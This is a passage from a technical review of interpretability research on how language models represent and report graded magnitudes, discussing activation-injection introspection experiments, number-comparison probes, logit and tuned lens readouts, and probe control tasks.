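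Hahami and colleagues infer "graded sensitivity to perturbation magnitude" because accuracy was higher for the pair (3, 7) than for (3, 5). But the change from (3, 5) to (3, 7) makes the stronger injection stronger as well as making the difference larger. The pairs (2, 6) and (3, 7) are more informative because their differences are equal. Three simple accounts of what the model compares all fail to predict which was easier:

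| What the model compares | (2, 6) | (3, 7) | Pair predicted to be easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in strength | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| Ratio of strengths | 3.0 | 2.3 | (2, 6) |
| Difference after normalisation | 0.29 | 0.17 | (2, 6) |

The last row assumes that v is perpendicular to the original vector and that the latter has length 2.46, the value Rubin and colleagues measured one layer earlier. Normalisation then leaves a component of α/√(α² + 2.46²) along v, which levels off as α grows. All three accounts conflict with the 10-point advantage for (3, 7). Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain that advantage, since each figure covers 600 answers, though the answers involve only ten concept vectors.

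The result requires that the effect of an injection grow more from strength 6 to 7 than from 2 to 3. A graded variable that rises faster at higher strengths would do this. So would all-or-none detection. Suppose the model either detects the injection in a sentence or misses it completely, with detection more likely at higher strengths. If it detects exactly one injection, it names that sentence. If it detects both or neither, it guesses. Its accuracy is then

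accuracy = ½ + ½ (p_strong − p_weak)

where p_strong and p_weak are the chances of detecting each injection. Detection rates of 30, 32, 76 and 98 per cent at strengths 2, 3, 6 and 7 would give exactly 73 per cent for (2, 6) and 83 per cent for (3, 7). These rates are invented, but they fit the localisation result at the same injection layer. An accuracy of 76 per cent among ten sentences at strength 5 corresponds to a detection rate of about 73 per cent, because the model guesses correctly in a tenth of the remaining cases. On this account the model never represents how strong an injection is, and accuracy still rises when the stronger injection gets stronger.

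Testing two strengths that the model detects nearly every time would help to separate the accounts. If detection is all-or-none, the model should have to guess which injection was stronger, whereas a graded variable should still favour the stronger one unless it has levelled off. The logit differences would help more, but Hahami and colleagues report only accuracies, although they calculated a difference for every answer. If detection is all-or-none, these differences should form one cluster for each combination of detected and missed injections.

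Another useful control would be to ask which sentence received the weaker injection. A model that names whichever sentence seems most disturbed, without processing the comparison in the question, would do well on the original question but fail this one.

### Detection rates at different strengths

Other studies measured how often models report a single disturbance as it gets stronger. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) used random disturbances instead of concepts. They disturbed the activations at the tokens of one sentence, either by setting random entries of the attention and MLP outputs to zero and scaling up the rest (dropout) or by adding random numbers (Gaussian noise). In their main experiments, they did this at every layer rather than at a single injection layer. All eight models identified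 which of two sentences had been disturbed with around 80 per cent accuracy or more, and most reached 100 per cent.

They first fixed a range of strengths for each model. The bottom was the last strength before localisation accuracy changed from its undisturbed level. The top was the last strength at which the model still answered at least 95 per cent of easy comprehension questions correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gave dropout rates from 6 to 46 per cent. Using strengths within these ranges, they showed the model one sentence and asked whether they had disturbed it.

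Without a disturbance, no model said "Yes" more than 12.6 per cent of the time. At the highest strengths in the range, most models said "Yes" at least 66 per cent of the time for dropout and 95.9 per cent for noise. In five of the eight models, the share of "Yes" answers followed a rough S-shape as strength increased. The low start is partly due to how the researchers chose the range. A general bias towards "Yes" does not explain the rise, because no model said "Yes" more than 17.1 per cent of the time when disturbed sentences were followed by questions such as whether the sentence was in French.

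An S-shaped curve fits a graded signal. If the signal is g·α plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, and the model says "Yes" when it exceeds a criterion c, then

P("Yes") = Φ((g·α − c) / s)

As with accuracy by layer, discrete detection gives the same curve if it succeeds more often at higher strengths.

A stronger disturbance also doesn't always make a categorical answer more accurate. When Fornasiere and colleagues asked which kind of disturbance they had applied, Gemma4-31B's accuracy on noise often fell as the noise grew. Qwen3-32B correctly identified noise 4.4 per cent of the time at the lowest strength and 14.5 per cent at the highest. When the options were worded as "masking" and "jitter" instead of "dropout" and "noise", it identified noise up to 86.7 per cent of the time. The wording of the options can therefore affect accuracy as much as the strength of the disturbance.

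*Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) used LoRA to train seven models to report injections and name the injected concept. Gemma 2 9B detected none of the held-out concepts before training and 90.8 per cent afterwards, with no false alarms on clean prompts. The injection was at layer 28 of 42, on the last token of the prompt. The vectors were not rescaled, so a strength of 1 means the original difference between a concept and the neutral words. Detection rose from 0 per cent at strength 0.5 to 56 per cent at 1 and 94 per cent at 2.

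Fonseca Rivera and Africa consider this sharp rise consistent with a graded signal and a fixed criterion, as in the formula above. The fit is poor at low strengths. With the noise scaled to 1, the rates at strengths 1 and 2 imply

P(detection) = Φ(1.40·α − 1.25)

which gives 29 per cent at strength 0.5 and 11 per cent false alarms at strength 0. The observed figure is zero in both cases, even though the training examples labelled injections of strength 0.5 as real injections. Differences between concepts would make the average curve flatter, so the curve for a single concept is probably at least as steep. The signal may grow faster than α, or the layers may contain a threshold of their own.

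The trained model also doesn't report the size of disturbances in general. A quarter of the detection examples without a matching report used random vectors of the same length, for which the correct response was a denial, and the model learned to reject 94 per cent of these. Its detection rate depended closely on the direction of the injected vector. It detected almost none of the vectors from one alternative method, principal component analysis, although they had the same length.

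### From the injection layer to the answer

The detection rates above come from the models' final answers. Hahami and colleagues also applied the logit lens to a localisation task with five sentences. They kept the injection at layer 2 with a strength of 6 and measured accuracy at later readout layers:

| Readout layer | Accuracy | Accuracy above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 10% |
| 12 | 60% | 50% |
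| 20 | 72% | 65% |

The last column corrects for the 20 per cent that guessing would give. Accuracy rises mostly between readout layers 4 and 12 and levels off after layer 20. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the model gradually integrates the signal into an answer. Average accuracy again can't rule out sudden changes at scattered layers. The paper has no lens reading for the strength comparison, so it doesn't show at what depth a report of strength appears.

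The same paper argues that late injections fail because too few layers remain to turn the signal into an answer, and because later layers shrink the disturbance. This may hold for the original Llama-3.1-8B, but it isn't a general limit. After detection training and testing with injections at 83 per cent of its depth, Gemma 2 9B detected all of them with only about seven layers remaining. With injections at 25 per cent, it reported an injection on every clean prompt. The two tasks differ because Fonseca Rivera and Africa usually injected at the last prompt token, where the answer forms, while a signal from an earlier sentence has to reach that token through attention. Even so, at injection layer 28 the trained model detected 88 per cent of injections at the first token.

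A different readout shows an abrupt change. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector at one of ten labelled tokens, or injected nothing, and asked the model for the token's label or "none". They clustered the models' activations at the last prompt position and measured how well the clusters matched the injected positions. In all three models, the match improved sharply between two neighbouring layers. In Llama-3.1-8B the jump came at readout layer 17, well after the layer where Hahami and colleagues' lens reached 60 per cent.

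The two curves need not agree, because the tasks and injections differ. The methods could also give different curves for the same vectors. Clustering picks up whatever varies most between prompts. If the signal for position grows steadily, the clusters will suddenly match the positions once that signal exceeds the other differences between prompts. The lens measures only the signal along the directions of the answer tokens, and that signal may become visible earlier or later.

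The abrupt change occurs at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 24 in Qwen3-4B. For multiple-choice questions, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found hard decision layers at 18 and 25 in models of the same families and sizes. Zou and colleagues number attention heads from zero. If they number layers the same way and the multiple-choice study counts from one, the layers are identical. The two tasks have little in common except that the model must choose one of several labelled options, so the match supports the idea that this layer turns an existing preference into a label, although two models are too few to rule out coincidence. Consistent with this idea, Zou and colleagues trace the reported position largely to one or two attention heads in this layer.

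Fonseca Rivera and Africa used the logit lens on their detection-trained Gemma. The injection at layer 28 lowered the signal for a detection report at that layer. The signal recovered over the next six layers, and by readout layer 34 it was above its level on clean prompts. Their main comparison tracked the token "I", which is an imprecise marker of detection because it begins two of the five affirmative replies in the training data ("I detect …") and two of the five denials ("I do not detect …"). The logit of "Yes" minus that of "No" would be better if the model answers in that form. Readouts in the last layers also need care, because other work cited in the paper found detection signals that those layers suppress.

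They also measured the difference between the vectors with and without an injection, and compared its direction with the average difference at layer 41, the last layer. The cosine between the two rose from about 0.2 at readout layer 28 to about 0.75 at layer 41, without a jump at any layer. The cosine's standard deviation across 18 concepts was below 0.05, so the smooth rise isn't an average of sudden changes at different layers. Some of the rise comes from using the last layer as the reference, since neighbouring layers share most of their vector.

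To test which layers contribute, Fonseca Rivera and Africa froze attention outputs at the values they have without an injection. The figures are the model's probability of reporting a detection:

| Layers with frozen attention | "anger" | "fear" | "love" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.723 | 0.498 | 0.520 |
| 29–30 | 0.535 | 0.535 | 0.387 |
| 29–34 | 0.512 | 0.461 | 0.365 |
| 29–37 | 0.482 | 0.434 | 0.332 |
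| 29–41 | 0.393 | 0.393 | 0.332 |
| No injection | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.348 |

Freezing only layers 29 and 30 removed half of the injection's effect for "anger" and about three quarters for "love", but slightly increased it for "fear". Freezing all the layers from 29 to 41 brought the probability close to the level without an injection. These results fit a report built up across many layers better than a decision made at one layer. The evidence is limited because it covers three concepts and each condition also freezes every layer frozen in the previous one. Layers 35 to 41 may look unimportant only because the earlier freezing had already removed most of what they would respond to.

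### Training on position and testing on strength

Hahami, Sinha and Jain asked whether fine-tuning could improve such reports. They used LoRA to train three Llama models on the ten-sentence task, using cross-entropy loss on the number of the disturbed sentence. In the most successful version, they drew the injection layer at random from 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 and the strength from 1, 2, 5 and 10. They did not train the models to report strength. They then tested the models on both tasks with held-out concepts and averaged the results over injection layers and strengths.

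| Model and training target | Localisation: before, after | Strength comparison: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, position | 9.6%, 60.6% | 30.2%, 47.8% |
| Llama-1B, position and concept name | 9.6%, 55.5% | 30.2%, 52.2% |
| Llama-3B, position | 14.4%, 34.7% | 41.6%, 42.5% |
| Llama-8B, position | 16.8%, 28.3% | 44.1%, 48.1% |

The gain in localisation for Llama-1B is large, and more impressive than it looks from the score of 60.6 per cent. The model has 16 layers, and a vector added to a sentence after the last layer can't reach the answer position. If layer 15 in their numbering is the last one, even a perfect model would average only 85 per cent.

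The gain in strength comparison is much harder to interpret, because the best Llama-1B result is 52.2 per cent and chance is 50. Hahami, Sinha and Jain describe the gain as generalisation to a task the model never trained on. However, the version that located injections best stayed below chance on strength, and Llama-3B more than doubled its localisation accuracy while its accuracy at comparing strengths barely changed.

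The paper doesn't explain why the untrained Llama-1B scored only 30.2 per cent. According to the paper, the score is the share of correct answers, with each pair of sentences tested in both orders, so a model that always said "1" would score exactly 50 per cent. A score of 30.2 per cent would mean that the model chose the more weakly injected sentence about 70 per cent of the time. That is possible, since the strengths were as high as 50 and such an injection might make a model avoid the sentence.

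The scoring may also have differed from the description. If a pair counted as correct only when the model was right in both orders, random guessing would score 25 per cent, so 30.2 would be close to chance and 52.2 well above it. Under the stated rule, however, training mostly removed a preference for the weaker injection. The answers to individual pairs would show which rule was used.

The best scores are weak evidence of what the models can do. After training, Llama-1B reached 100 per cent on both tasks for at least one combination of layer and strength, up from 15.4 per cent for localisation and 49.9 per cent for strength. The untrained Llama-3B and Llama-8B also have best scores of 100 per cent in the same table, but elsewhere in the paper they peak at only about 65 and 88 per cent on an easier version of localisation with five sentences. This suggests that some of the 100s come from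 small groups of trials. The highest of many scores also tends to overstate a model's ability, because it partly reflects luck.

The scores for Llama-8B trained on random vectors are also inconsistent. The main results give 16.8 and 44.1 per cent, identical to the untrained model, while the appendix gives 10.0 per cent for both tasks. A strength score of 10.0 per cent is far below the 50 per cent expected by chance, so it may be a placeholder or the result of a failed run.

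Even if training on place clearly transferred to strength, this wouldn't show that the model had learned to estimate magnitude. The correct label in training was the same whether the strength was 1 or 10, so the loss did not reward retaining information about strength once the model had found the sentence. When two sentences contain injections, a model that looks for a disturbed sentence may pick the one that produces the larger response, whether that response is graded or all-or-none. The test pairs were (1, 5), (2, 10) and (10, 50), and a model that detects an injection of strength 5 but misses one of strength 1 gets the first pair right without comparing their strengths.

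A readout at each layer could make the effect of training clearer, but the paper doesn't include one. Its LoRA training left the unembedding unchanged, so readouts from before and after training would be comparable. There also seems to be no published study comparing a position-trained model with a strength-trained one. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work. It used LoRA to train models to state the activation of a particular neuron at a particular token, which is a numerical report about the model's own internal state. But according to Rubin and colleagues' summary of the work, accurate reports can rely on information that merely correlates with the activation, and training on interventions reduces this dependence.

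A direct comparison could train two copies of a model on the same prompts. Each prompt would have two sentences, one of them with an injection at one of many strengths. One copy would learn to answer "1" or "2" according to the injection's position, and the other would learn to answer "1" for weak injections and "2" for strong ones. Only the training labels would differ. Researchers could then make the same plot as for the packing lists at every readout layer, with strength in place of weight. If position training discards magnitude, the first model's plot should be flat across all strengths it detects, with a separate band for each position. The second model must keep some information about strength, and its plot would show whether that information reaches the answer tokens as a slope or only as a step at the boundary between weak and strong.

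## Can a model hold a magnitude that its answer tokens do not show?

Even if such a plot showed flat bands, the model could still hold the strength in directions that the answer logits do not measure. Experiments with numbers are a good way to check this because researchers know the correct magnitude exactly.

### A sign that depends on a difference

The simplest example is a one-layer transformer trained from scratch on two-digit subtraction. Given a problem such as "46−16=", it has to produce a sign token, "+" or "−", before the number. The sign has only two values, but the model derives it from a graded quantity.

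Call the two numbers a and b. At the "=" token, two of the model's four attention heads attend mainly to a and the other two mainly to b. What they pass on to the neurons responsible for the sign changes in a roughly straight line with each number's value, with opposite slopes for a and b. The input to such a neuron is therefore approximately

n = c₁(a − b) + c₂

For one typical neuron, c₁ is −0.024 and c₂ is 0.126. The neuron passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. When it is active, it lowers the logit of "+" and raises the logit of "−". All the neurons together produce roughly

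z("+") = 18.6 − m · max(0, b − a)

z("−") = 6.2 + m · max(0, b − a)

where m is a positive constant. If a is at least as large as b, "+" leads by a fixed 12.4 and is the default answer. If b is larger, each further unit of difference moves the two logits 2m closer together and then, once "−" leads, further apart.

The formula can't be exact near the boundary, because the logit for "−" would still be well below its competitors' when b is only slightly larger than a. Yet the model gets the sign right 98.5 per cent of the time. The typical neuron suggests how the model avoids most of these errors. Its input crosses zero at a − b = 5.25, so it starts to respond while a is still about five larger than b.

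A plot of z("−") − z("+") against b − a would show a sloping band for negative answers and a flat one for positive answers. But the neurons' inputs vary with b − a in both cases, so the model has computed a magnitude for positive answers that the logits of its sign tokens do not show. The typical neuron's input is −0.59 for 46−16 and −1.65 for 90−16, and both become zero at the next step.

The sign depends on these neurons. Removing the 270 (out of 512) whose inputs clearly vary with a − b cuts accuracy to 12.7 per cent, while removing the other 242 changes almost nothing. Replacing every neuron's input with its straight-line approximation still leaves accuracy at 97.9 per cent. (The 12.7 per cent is well below the 50.5 per cent that a constant "+" would score, so removing the neurons must do more damage than hiding the difference.)

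### From graded numbers to a binary flag

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found something similar in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a pretrained model with 28 layers. They asked it for the larger of two two-digit numbers. By layer 13, the model represents each number's size along a single direction of the residual stream. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's size to the position of the second, so that one vector contains both. Neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine these partial comparisons into one direction whose binary value indicates which number is larger.

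Patching supports this account. When the researchers copied activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into a prompt with 3 and 10, the model answered 3. The patch transferred the information that the first number was larger, not the number 60 itself. This is the mixed case, in which a graded estimate feeds a threshold, here around the middle of the model. However, the two numbers always differed by at least 10, so the experiment doesn't show whether the flag is graded for closer pairs. Hindupur and colleagues also point out that their interventions show these directions are sufficient to change the answer, but not that they are necessary.

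An answer margin can also look more graded than the computation behind it. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger, then tried to predict the model's preference, measured as a difference in log-probability, from properties of the two quantities. The figures below show the share of variance (R²) that each set of properties explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. "Close pairs" differ by a factor of less than about 1.6.

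| Properties | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the two lengths | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Size of the differences in numeral and unit | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The margin has a clear slope when plotted against the true ratio, largely because the longer length usually has the larger unit or the larger numeral. The slope alone is therefore weak evidence that the model makes a graded estimate of length, and the last row, which contains no magnitudes, predicts the margin better than the true ratio does. The model does have some graded information, since interventions on subspaces fitted to the two differences also changed its answers. For the packing lists, these results suggest giving every weight in kilograms and checking that the margin still grows with the total when the numerals look alike.

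### Numbers that models represent but fail to compare

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, compared what probes could recover with what models answered. They asked seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters which of two numbers in different notations was larger, such as 5.7 × 10² or 580, and included one solved example in the prompt. They also trained linear probes on 8,000 such problems and tested them on 1,600 others.

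One set of probes predicted the logarithm of each number from the vector at its last token. At the best layer of Mistral-7B, the median error was about 2.3 per cent of the number's value. Another set used the vector at the end of the prompt, where the model starts its answer. In this set, a regression probe recovered log₂(a/b), a measure of how many times larger one number is than the other, and a classifier recovered which was larger. The table compares the classifier's accuracy with that of the models' own answers, in per cent.

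| Model | Probe on original model | Answers, original | Answers, fine-tuned | Answers, fine-tuned with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
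| Qwen3-8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 96.4 | 57.3 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

The gap between the first two columns is large, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the probe learned from 8,000 labelled problems and the model was given only one. Some models also failed for reasons unrelated to magnitude. Llama-2-7B always chose the number in the same position as the correct answer in the example, and its choice switched position when the researchers swapped the order of the numbers in the example. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 8,000 problems closed most of the gap.

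The last column is for models trained with an additional objective. Yuchi and colleagues attached the classifier probe at 90 per cent of the model's depth and added its loss, with a small weight, to the usual cross-entropy on the answer. This did change the models' answers, raising average accuracy by 3.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning (the paper's abstract mistakenly calls this a gain over the base models). Half of that gain comes from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and Llama-3.1 got slightly worse, by about as much as chance could explain.

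The paper concludes that better internal knowledge of numbers causes better answers. However, the added loss only trained the vector to show which number was larger, which is a category rather than a graded magnitude. A loss that rewarded accurate magnitudes didn't help, possibly because the magnitudes were already accurate. The experiment therefore shows that a second training signal for the category can improve the answers, but leaves open whether the models use the magnitude to find the category.

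*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the reverse pattern, in which models could compare quantities but not name them. One model never gave the correct number for pictures with 50 to 99 objects, a range beyond its training, but it was still right more than 70 per cent of the time when asked which of two quantities was larger. A readout of the number tokens would suggest that the model had no information about the count. To do better than chance on the comparisons, though, it must have used some information about quantity, which a probe could not have shown.

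### Logarithmic distances between numbers

Under Weber's law, which comes from nineteenth-century research on perception, the smallest difference people can notice is proportional to the size of what they are judging. A logarithmic internal scale would produce this, because 10 and 20 are as far apart on it as 100 and 200. People's reaction times in number comparisons also suggest a compressed scale of this kind, according to *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026).

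*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for a magnitude scale in language models. Cacioli placed each of 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in five different sentences, averaged each number's vectors, and measured the distance between every pair of averages. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rank correlation of these distances with differences in the numbers' logarithms was 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for differences in the numbers themselves.

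Part of this could come from the length of the numbers, like the step at 10 in his other study. Cacioli reports that log-magnitude explains 55 to 63 per cent of the variance in distances and the number of digits 8 to 15 per cent. He also calls these figures partial R², which would make them shares of the variance left unexplained by the other factor rather than of the total. Either way, magnitude explains more than length. But the analysis includes only the number of digits, not which digits they are, so it doesn't rule out a code that stores each digit separately.

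If the model's graded estimate of weight were logarithmic, the plot for the packing lists would show a curved band, steeper below the 50-kilogram limit than above it. Lists of 10 and 90 kilograms are both 40 kilograms from the limit, but on a logarithmic scale 10 is 2.7 times as far from 50 as 90 is. A researcher who expected a straight line might mistake the flatter part above 50 kilograms for a discrete decision.

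The same models' answers didn't always reflect these distances. Llama correctly compared numbers in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", 78.5 per cent of the time, and did better when the ratio between the numbers was larger. Distances between durations and between lengths were also roughly logarithmic, yet Llama and Mistral compared durations and lengths no better than chance. Mixed units may be the reason, as those questions mixed minutes with hours and metres with kilometres. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit but did not.

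With the prompts from his first patching experiment, both models scored at least 97.6 per cent on comparisons of plain numbers. He also describes Mistral as unable to turn its magnitudes into comparisons, because it scored 50 per cent even on pairs of plain numbers with other prompts, but that can't be a general inability.

Cacioli tested whether the models use this geometry by fitting a probe for log-magnitude and shifting their activations along its direction. In Llama at layer 5, this changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as shifts in random directions. At layer 23, where the distances were closest to logarithmic, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random shifts. He concludes that the layer with the clearest geometry is not the one that does the comparison.

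The evidence for this conclusion is thin. In Mistral, the ratio was 2.9 at the early layer and 2.3 at the late one, a much smaller contrast. The absolute effect for Llama at layer 23 is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 0.1 percentage points in a table and 1.1 in the text. A late shift may also come after the model has compared the numbers. In the Qwen model that Hindupur and colleagues studied, the comparison takes place around layers 14 and 15, so changing a number's own vector after that would be too late to affect it.

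### What a tuned lens misses

Other research suggests that magnitude is only part of how models represent numbers. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, argue that the vectors combine sine waves of different lengths. A wave that repeats every 10 has the same value for 7, 17 and 27, so it identifies the last digit. Longer waves narrow down the rest, much as the hands of a clock together give the time. Their probe builds in this structure. It assigns a score to each number n from 0 to 999, using a set of waves

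a · sin(f·n + φ)

and learns the size a, frequency f and offset φ of each wave from the data.

They used the sinusoidal probe on numbers that Llama 3.2 1B splits into several tokens. In sentences from news articles, they tried to recover a number's earlier tokens from the vector at its last token. The probe identified the token just before the last one 99 per cent of the time. A tuned lens could recover tokens from at most two positions back, with about 50 per cent accuracy. Someone using only the lens would conclude that the last vector contains little information about the earlier tokens.

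The sinusoidal probe's advantage over the tuned lens may not come entirely from the sine waves. A standard tuned lens learns to match the model's next-token predictions, which are unlikely to include a piece of the number that the model has already read, while the sinusoidal probe learned directly from the pieces it had to recover. A linear probe with the same target would show how much the sine waves contribute. Whatever the cause, a study that relies on a lens can get a poor reading from a vector that contains the number almost perfectly.

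The choice of readout also affects claims about the layer at which an answer appears. The sinusoidal probe recovered the results of additions at earlier layers than a logit lens had suggested, and Štefánik and colleagues take this as evidence against gradual refinement of the answer. But an appendix to their paper shows the probe's average error falling gradually from layer to layer, so neither readout settles whether the model refines its answer gradually.

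In Llama 3.2 3B, probes found the right result for 26 per cent of the multiplications and 94 per cent of the divisions that the model got wrong. A problem counts as a success if the probe at any layer is right, which gives many chances to succeed. More convincingly, shifting the activations towards the probe's pattern for the correct result repaired up to 30 per cent of multiplication errors and up to 42 per cent of division errors in the models tested. These are the best results across layers, and the method requires knowing the correct result in advance, but they show that the pattern can influence the answer.

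### Checking what a probe has found

The subtraction model and the tuned lens show that it is a mistake to conclude from a flat or poor readout that the network holds no magnitude. Probes carry the opposite risk, because they can find a magnitude that the network never uses.

A probe can succeed by memorising. Cacioli's had 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers to fit, so it fitted them perfectly at every layer (R² = 1.0). It could have fitted 26 random values just as well. Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), measure this ability. The researcher gives each word a random label, trains the same kind of probe on those labels, and calculates

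selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If selectivity is low, the probe may owe its accuracy to its own capacity to learn. For quantities, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses errors instead:

probe error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

A probe with an average error of 4 kilograms on real weights and 20 on shuffled ones would score 0.8. The shuffling should give each number the same random value in every sentence. If the number 51 gets a new value each time, no probe can learn the control task, so even a probe that memorises will look selective.

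Control tasks also have limits. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe for parts of speech scored 74 per cent on random labels, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation contains nothing that helps with random labels. A vector that identifies each word precisely makes any labelling of those words easier to learn.

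Testing a probe on numbers absent from its training data is a more direct check. Štefánik and colleagues did this with new numbers from the same range as the old ones, and their probe still identified the number more than 80 per cent of the time at most layers. An unseen range is a harder test, but if the scale is logarithmic, a probe can do poorly even when the magnitude is present. Suppose a vector contains exactly the logarithm of the weight, and a probe is trained to predict kilograms from lists weighing 10 and 40 kilograms. It will fit both perfectly but predict about 58 for a 90-kilogram list. Training the probe to predict the logarithm avoids this.

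Testing a probe in new contexts can also show that it is narrow. Yuchi and colleagues' probes did much worse when trained on one notation and tested on the other, with R² falling to 0.56 in one direction and 0.34 in the reverse. Štefánik and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary text also worked on artificial arithmetic, but probes trained on artificial arithmetic did not transfer well to ordinary text. Another check is to apply the probe at a token where the quantity should be absent. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) did this for the difference between terms in a number sequence and reported negative R² values, meaning the probe did worse than always guessing the average.

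Even a probe that passes all these tests may be doing part of the computation itself, as with the sums in TabPFN. If the final vector contains log a and log b, a linear probe can subtract one from the other and find the larger number, even if the model never compared them. Yuchi and colleagues have some evidence that the models did compare them. In four of the seven models, the classifier was much better at comparing close numbers than probes that estimated magnitudes were, which suggests that those models' vectors contain a separate comparison.

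A fine-tuned model may also hold a magnitude left over from pretraining. Cacioli found that the base version of Llama-3-8B compared numbers at chance, yet its number distances were at least as close to logarithmic as those of the instruction-tuned version. A model fine-tuned on the packing lists might therefore still contain a readable weight even if it had learned a discrete decision that ignores the weight. Probing the original model as well would show whether the weight was there before fine-tuning, but not whether the fine-tuned model uses it.

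To establish that, researchers have to change the magnitude inside the model. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) did this for questions such as which of two footballers was born first. It used regression to find the subspace that contained the birth years, then altered the vectors within it, which changed the models' answers. For the packing lists, one could shift the vector by the equivalent of 5 kilograms towards the limit. If the model relies on a graded weight at that layer, lists of 51 kilograms should flip to "1" and lists of 90 kilograms should not. If the model no longer uses the weight, neither should flip.

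## When does the readout point to the wrong layer?

The readout can place the emergence layer too late if the residual stream already held the answer in a form the readout missed, or too early if it shows a lead that has nothing to do with the question. Earlier sections gave examples of missed information, such as the number tokens that a tuned lens couldn't recover and models whose separate output head leaves the old logits untrained. Ordinary fine-tuned models that keep their original output layer can also be misread in several ways.

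### Answers in directions that the output step does not read

Let w be the direction in the residual stream that separates "2" from "1" at the output, and let a be a direction orthogonal to w. Suppose a model writes its choice at layer 15 as a component of 1.5 along a. At layer 25, an MLP doubles that component and copies the result onto w. Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens reads 0 through layer 24 and 3 from layer 25, so the emergence layer is 25 even though the model chose at layer 15.

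Belrose and colleagues found that problems of this kind are common. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. For BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top token in more than half the layers was often the token the model had last read. nostalgebraist had tried to make the method work for GPT-Neo by running the model's last layer before the output step, but this helped only partly. A readout restricted to the answer letters hides this failure because it still ranks "A" to "D", all somewhere below the echoed word, and their order can look like a tentative choice.

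To see why the logit lens fails, Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of Pythia 12B's layers, which record how the coordinates of the vectors vary together. Two outlier coordinates dominated most layers. When they removed these, the matrices became less alike the further apart the layers were, and often changed sharply at the last layer. The tuned lens corrects for this drift with its matrix A_ℓ, and its offset b_ℓ approximates what the later layers add on average. The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens in every model they tried.

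The choice of lens can reverse a conclusion about depth. For each question in a set of tasks, Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which Pythia 12B's top token stopped changing. They also recorded how late in training the model had settled on its final answer to that question. One would expect questions that take longer to learn to need more layers. These are the rank correlations for four of the eleven tasks:

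| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| QNLI (does this sentence answer the question?) | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| QQP (do these questions mean the same?) | 0.59 | −0.34 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 0.16 | 0.35 |

On QQP, the questions that the model learned late in training settle in late layers according to one lens and in early layers according to the other. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation in eight of the eleven tasks. The true depths are unknown, so this doesn't prove that the tuned lens's depths are right, but on QQP and QNLI at least one lens must be badly wrong.

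Averages over many tokens are less sensitive. *Darkness Visible* compared the two lenses on GPT-2 Small, using the share of tokens for which the correct next token ranked first:

| Layer (from 0) | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The paper concludes that the same three phases appear under both lenses, with slow early gains, faster gains in layers 7 to 9 and a final phase, which is a fair description of the overall shape. But picking the layer with the steepest step gives layer 9 with the logit lens and layer 7 with the tuned lens, a large difference in a 12-layer model. With the tuned lens, the first layer adds almost as much as layer 7 (5.5 points against 5.6), so a slightly different sample of text could have moved the steepest step to layer 0.

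Researchers can check for a coordinate problem by looking at the top token in the whole vocabulary before restricting the readout to the allowed answers, then repeating the readout with a tuned lens. If the top token is a copy of the prompt's last word, or the emergence layer moves by several layers under the tuned lens, the logit lens alone cannot show at which layer the answer emerges.

### A tuned lens that runs ahead of the model

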